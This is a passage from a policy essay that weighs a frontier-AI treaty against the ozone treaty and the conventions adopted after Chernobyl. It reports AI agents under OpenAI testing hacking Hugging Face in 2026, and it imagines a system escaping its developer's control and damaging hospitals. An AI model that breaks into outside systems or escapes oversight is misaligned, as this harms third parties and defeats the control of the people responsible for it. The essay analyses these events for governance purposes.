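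CFCs in early 1985 differed from frontier AI only in pace on these scores, which are judgements like the earlier ones. Birmpili also gives the treaty some credit for the change in cost, writing that the protocol signalled to industry to invest in alternatives to chemicals that people had thought indispensable. If she is right, the treaty helped make restraint cheap, and governments that wait for cheap restraint before negotiating on AI may wait for something that only a treaty would produce.

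The history of CFCs also weakens one objection to an AI treaty, that AI is used almost everywhere. CFCs were too, but a small number of chemical companies made them, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Regulators could focus on the producers and leave the 240 sectors that used CFCs to buy the replacements. A treaty could similarly focus on the few companies that develop frontier AI, at least until open-weight models catch up.

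The comparison is less helpful on substitutes. The owner of a refrigerator doesn't care which gas is inside it, so a substitute could replace CFCs completely. Customers of frontier AI are paying for ability, and nothing could substitute for the ability that a cap would rule out. A rule about control might leave room for a substitute. If developers had to show that a model would stay under human control before they released it, they would have a commercial reason to invest in methods of showing it, much as chemical companies invested in new refrigerants. At present nobody can reliably do this for the most capable models, and there is no agreed test for control. Chemists in 1987, by contrast, knew they needed a gas that cooled well and did little harm to ozone, and they could test each candidate in a laboratory.

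The ozone treaty also had time to improve, because no country feared that a rival would gain a military lead by keeping its CFCs a few years longer. A frontier AI treaty could follow the ozone treaty's early steps by starting modestly, with incident reports and outside audits. Later steps would have to come much faster than they did for CFCs, and the climate convention shows that they may not come at all.

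### What a crisis would change

Jupille and colleagues expect states to create institutions mainly after a breakdown or a crisis, and AI has already had a small crisis. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Aguirre describes what followed at the General Assembly in September. The UN panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling" on the same day that Finland and Norway's declaration came out. President Trump then rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Two days after the panel's warning, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The following week Trump responded with the White House Accord, which is voluntary and American.

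A much worse accident might change his mind or his successor's. The nearest precedent is Chernobyl, where a Soviet reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until Swedish monitors had picked up the fallout. By 26 September the IAEA's members had adopted one convention on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and another on helping countries that have one, and the first took effect a month later. They could work so fast because the agency already had staff, members and voluntary guidelines on the same subject from the year before. A convention on the safety of the reactors themselves followed only in 1994, and it relies mostly on governments reviewing each other's reports.

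An AI disaster would probably have a similar effect. Governments would quickly accept a duty to report, especially if a draft and an organisation were ready, but would take much longer to agree on limits. They would agree more about the harm, at least the kind that had just happened. Some leaders would see more benefit in restraining everyone, including themselves. AI would still develop just as fast, and models would be just as hard to count.

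Much would depend on who seemed to be at fault. If a system escaped its developer's control and damaged hospitals in several countries, the United States and China might each see the next accident as their own problem. But if one blamed the other for an attack that did the same damage, they would be more likely to tighten chip controls and speed up military programmes.

The kind of model that caused the disaster would matter too. After Chernobyl, Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same design. If the model had open weights, governments could ban it but could not recall the copies, so any new treaty would mostly apply to later models.
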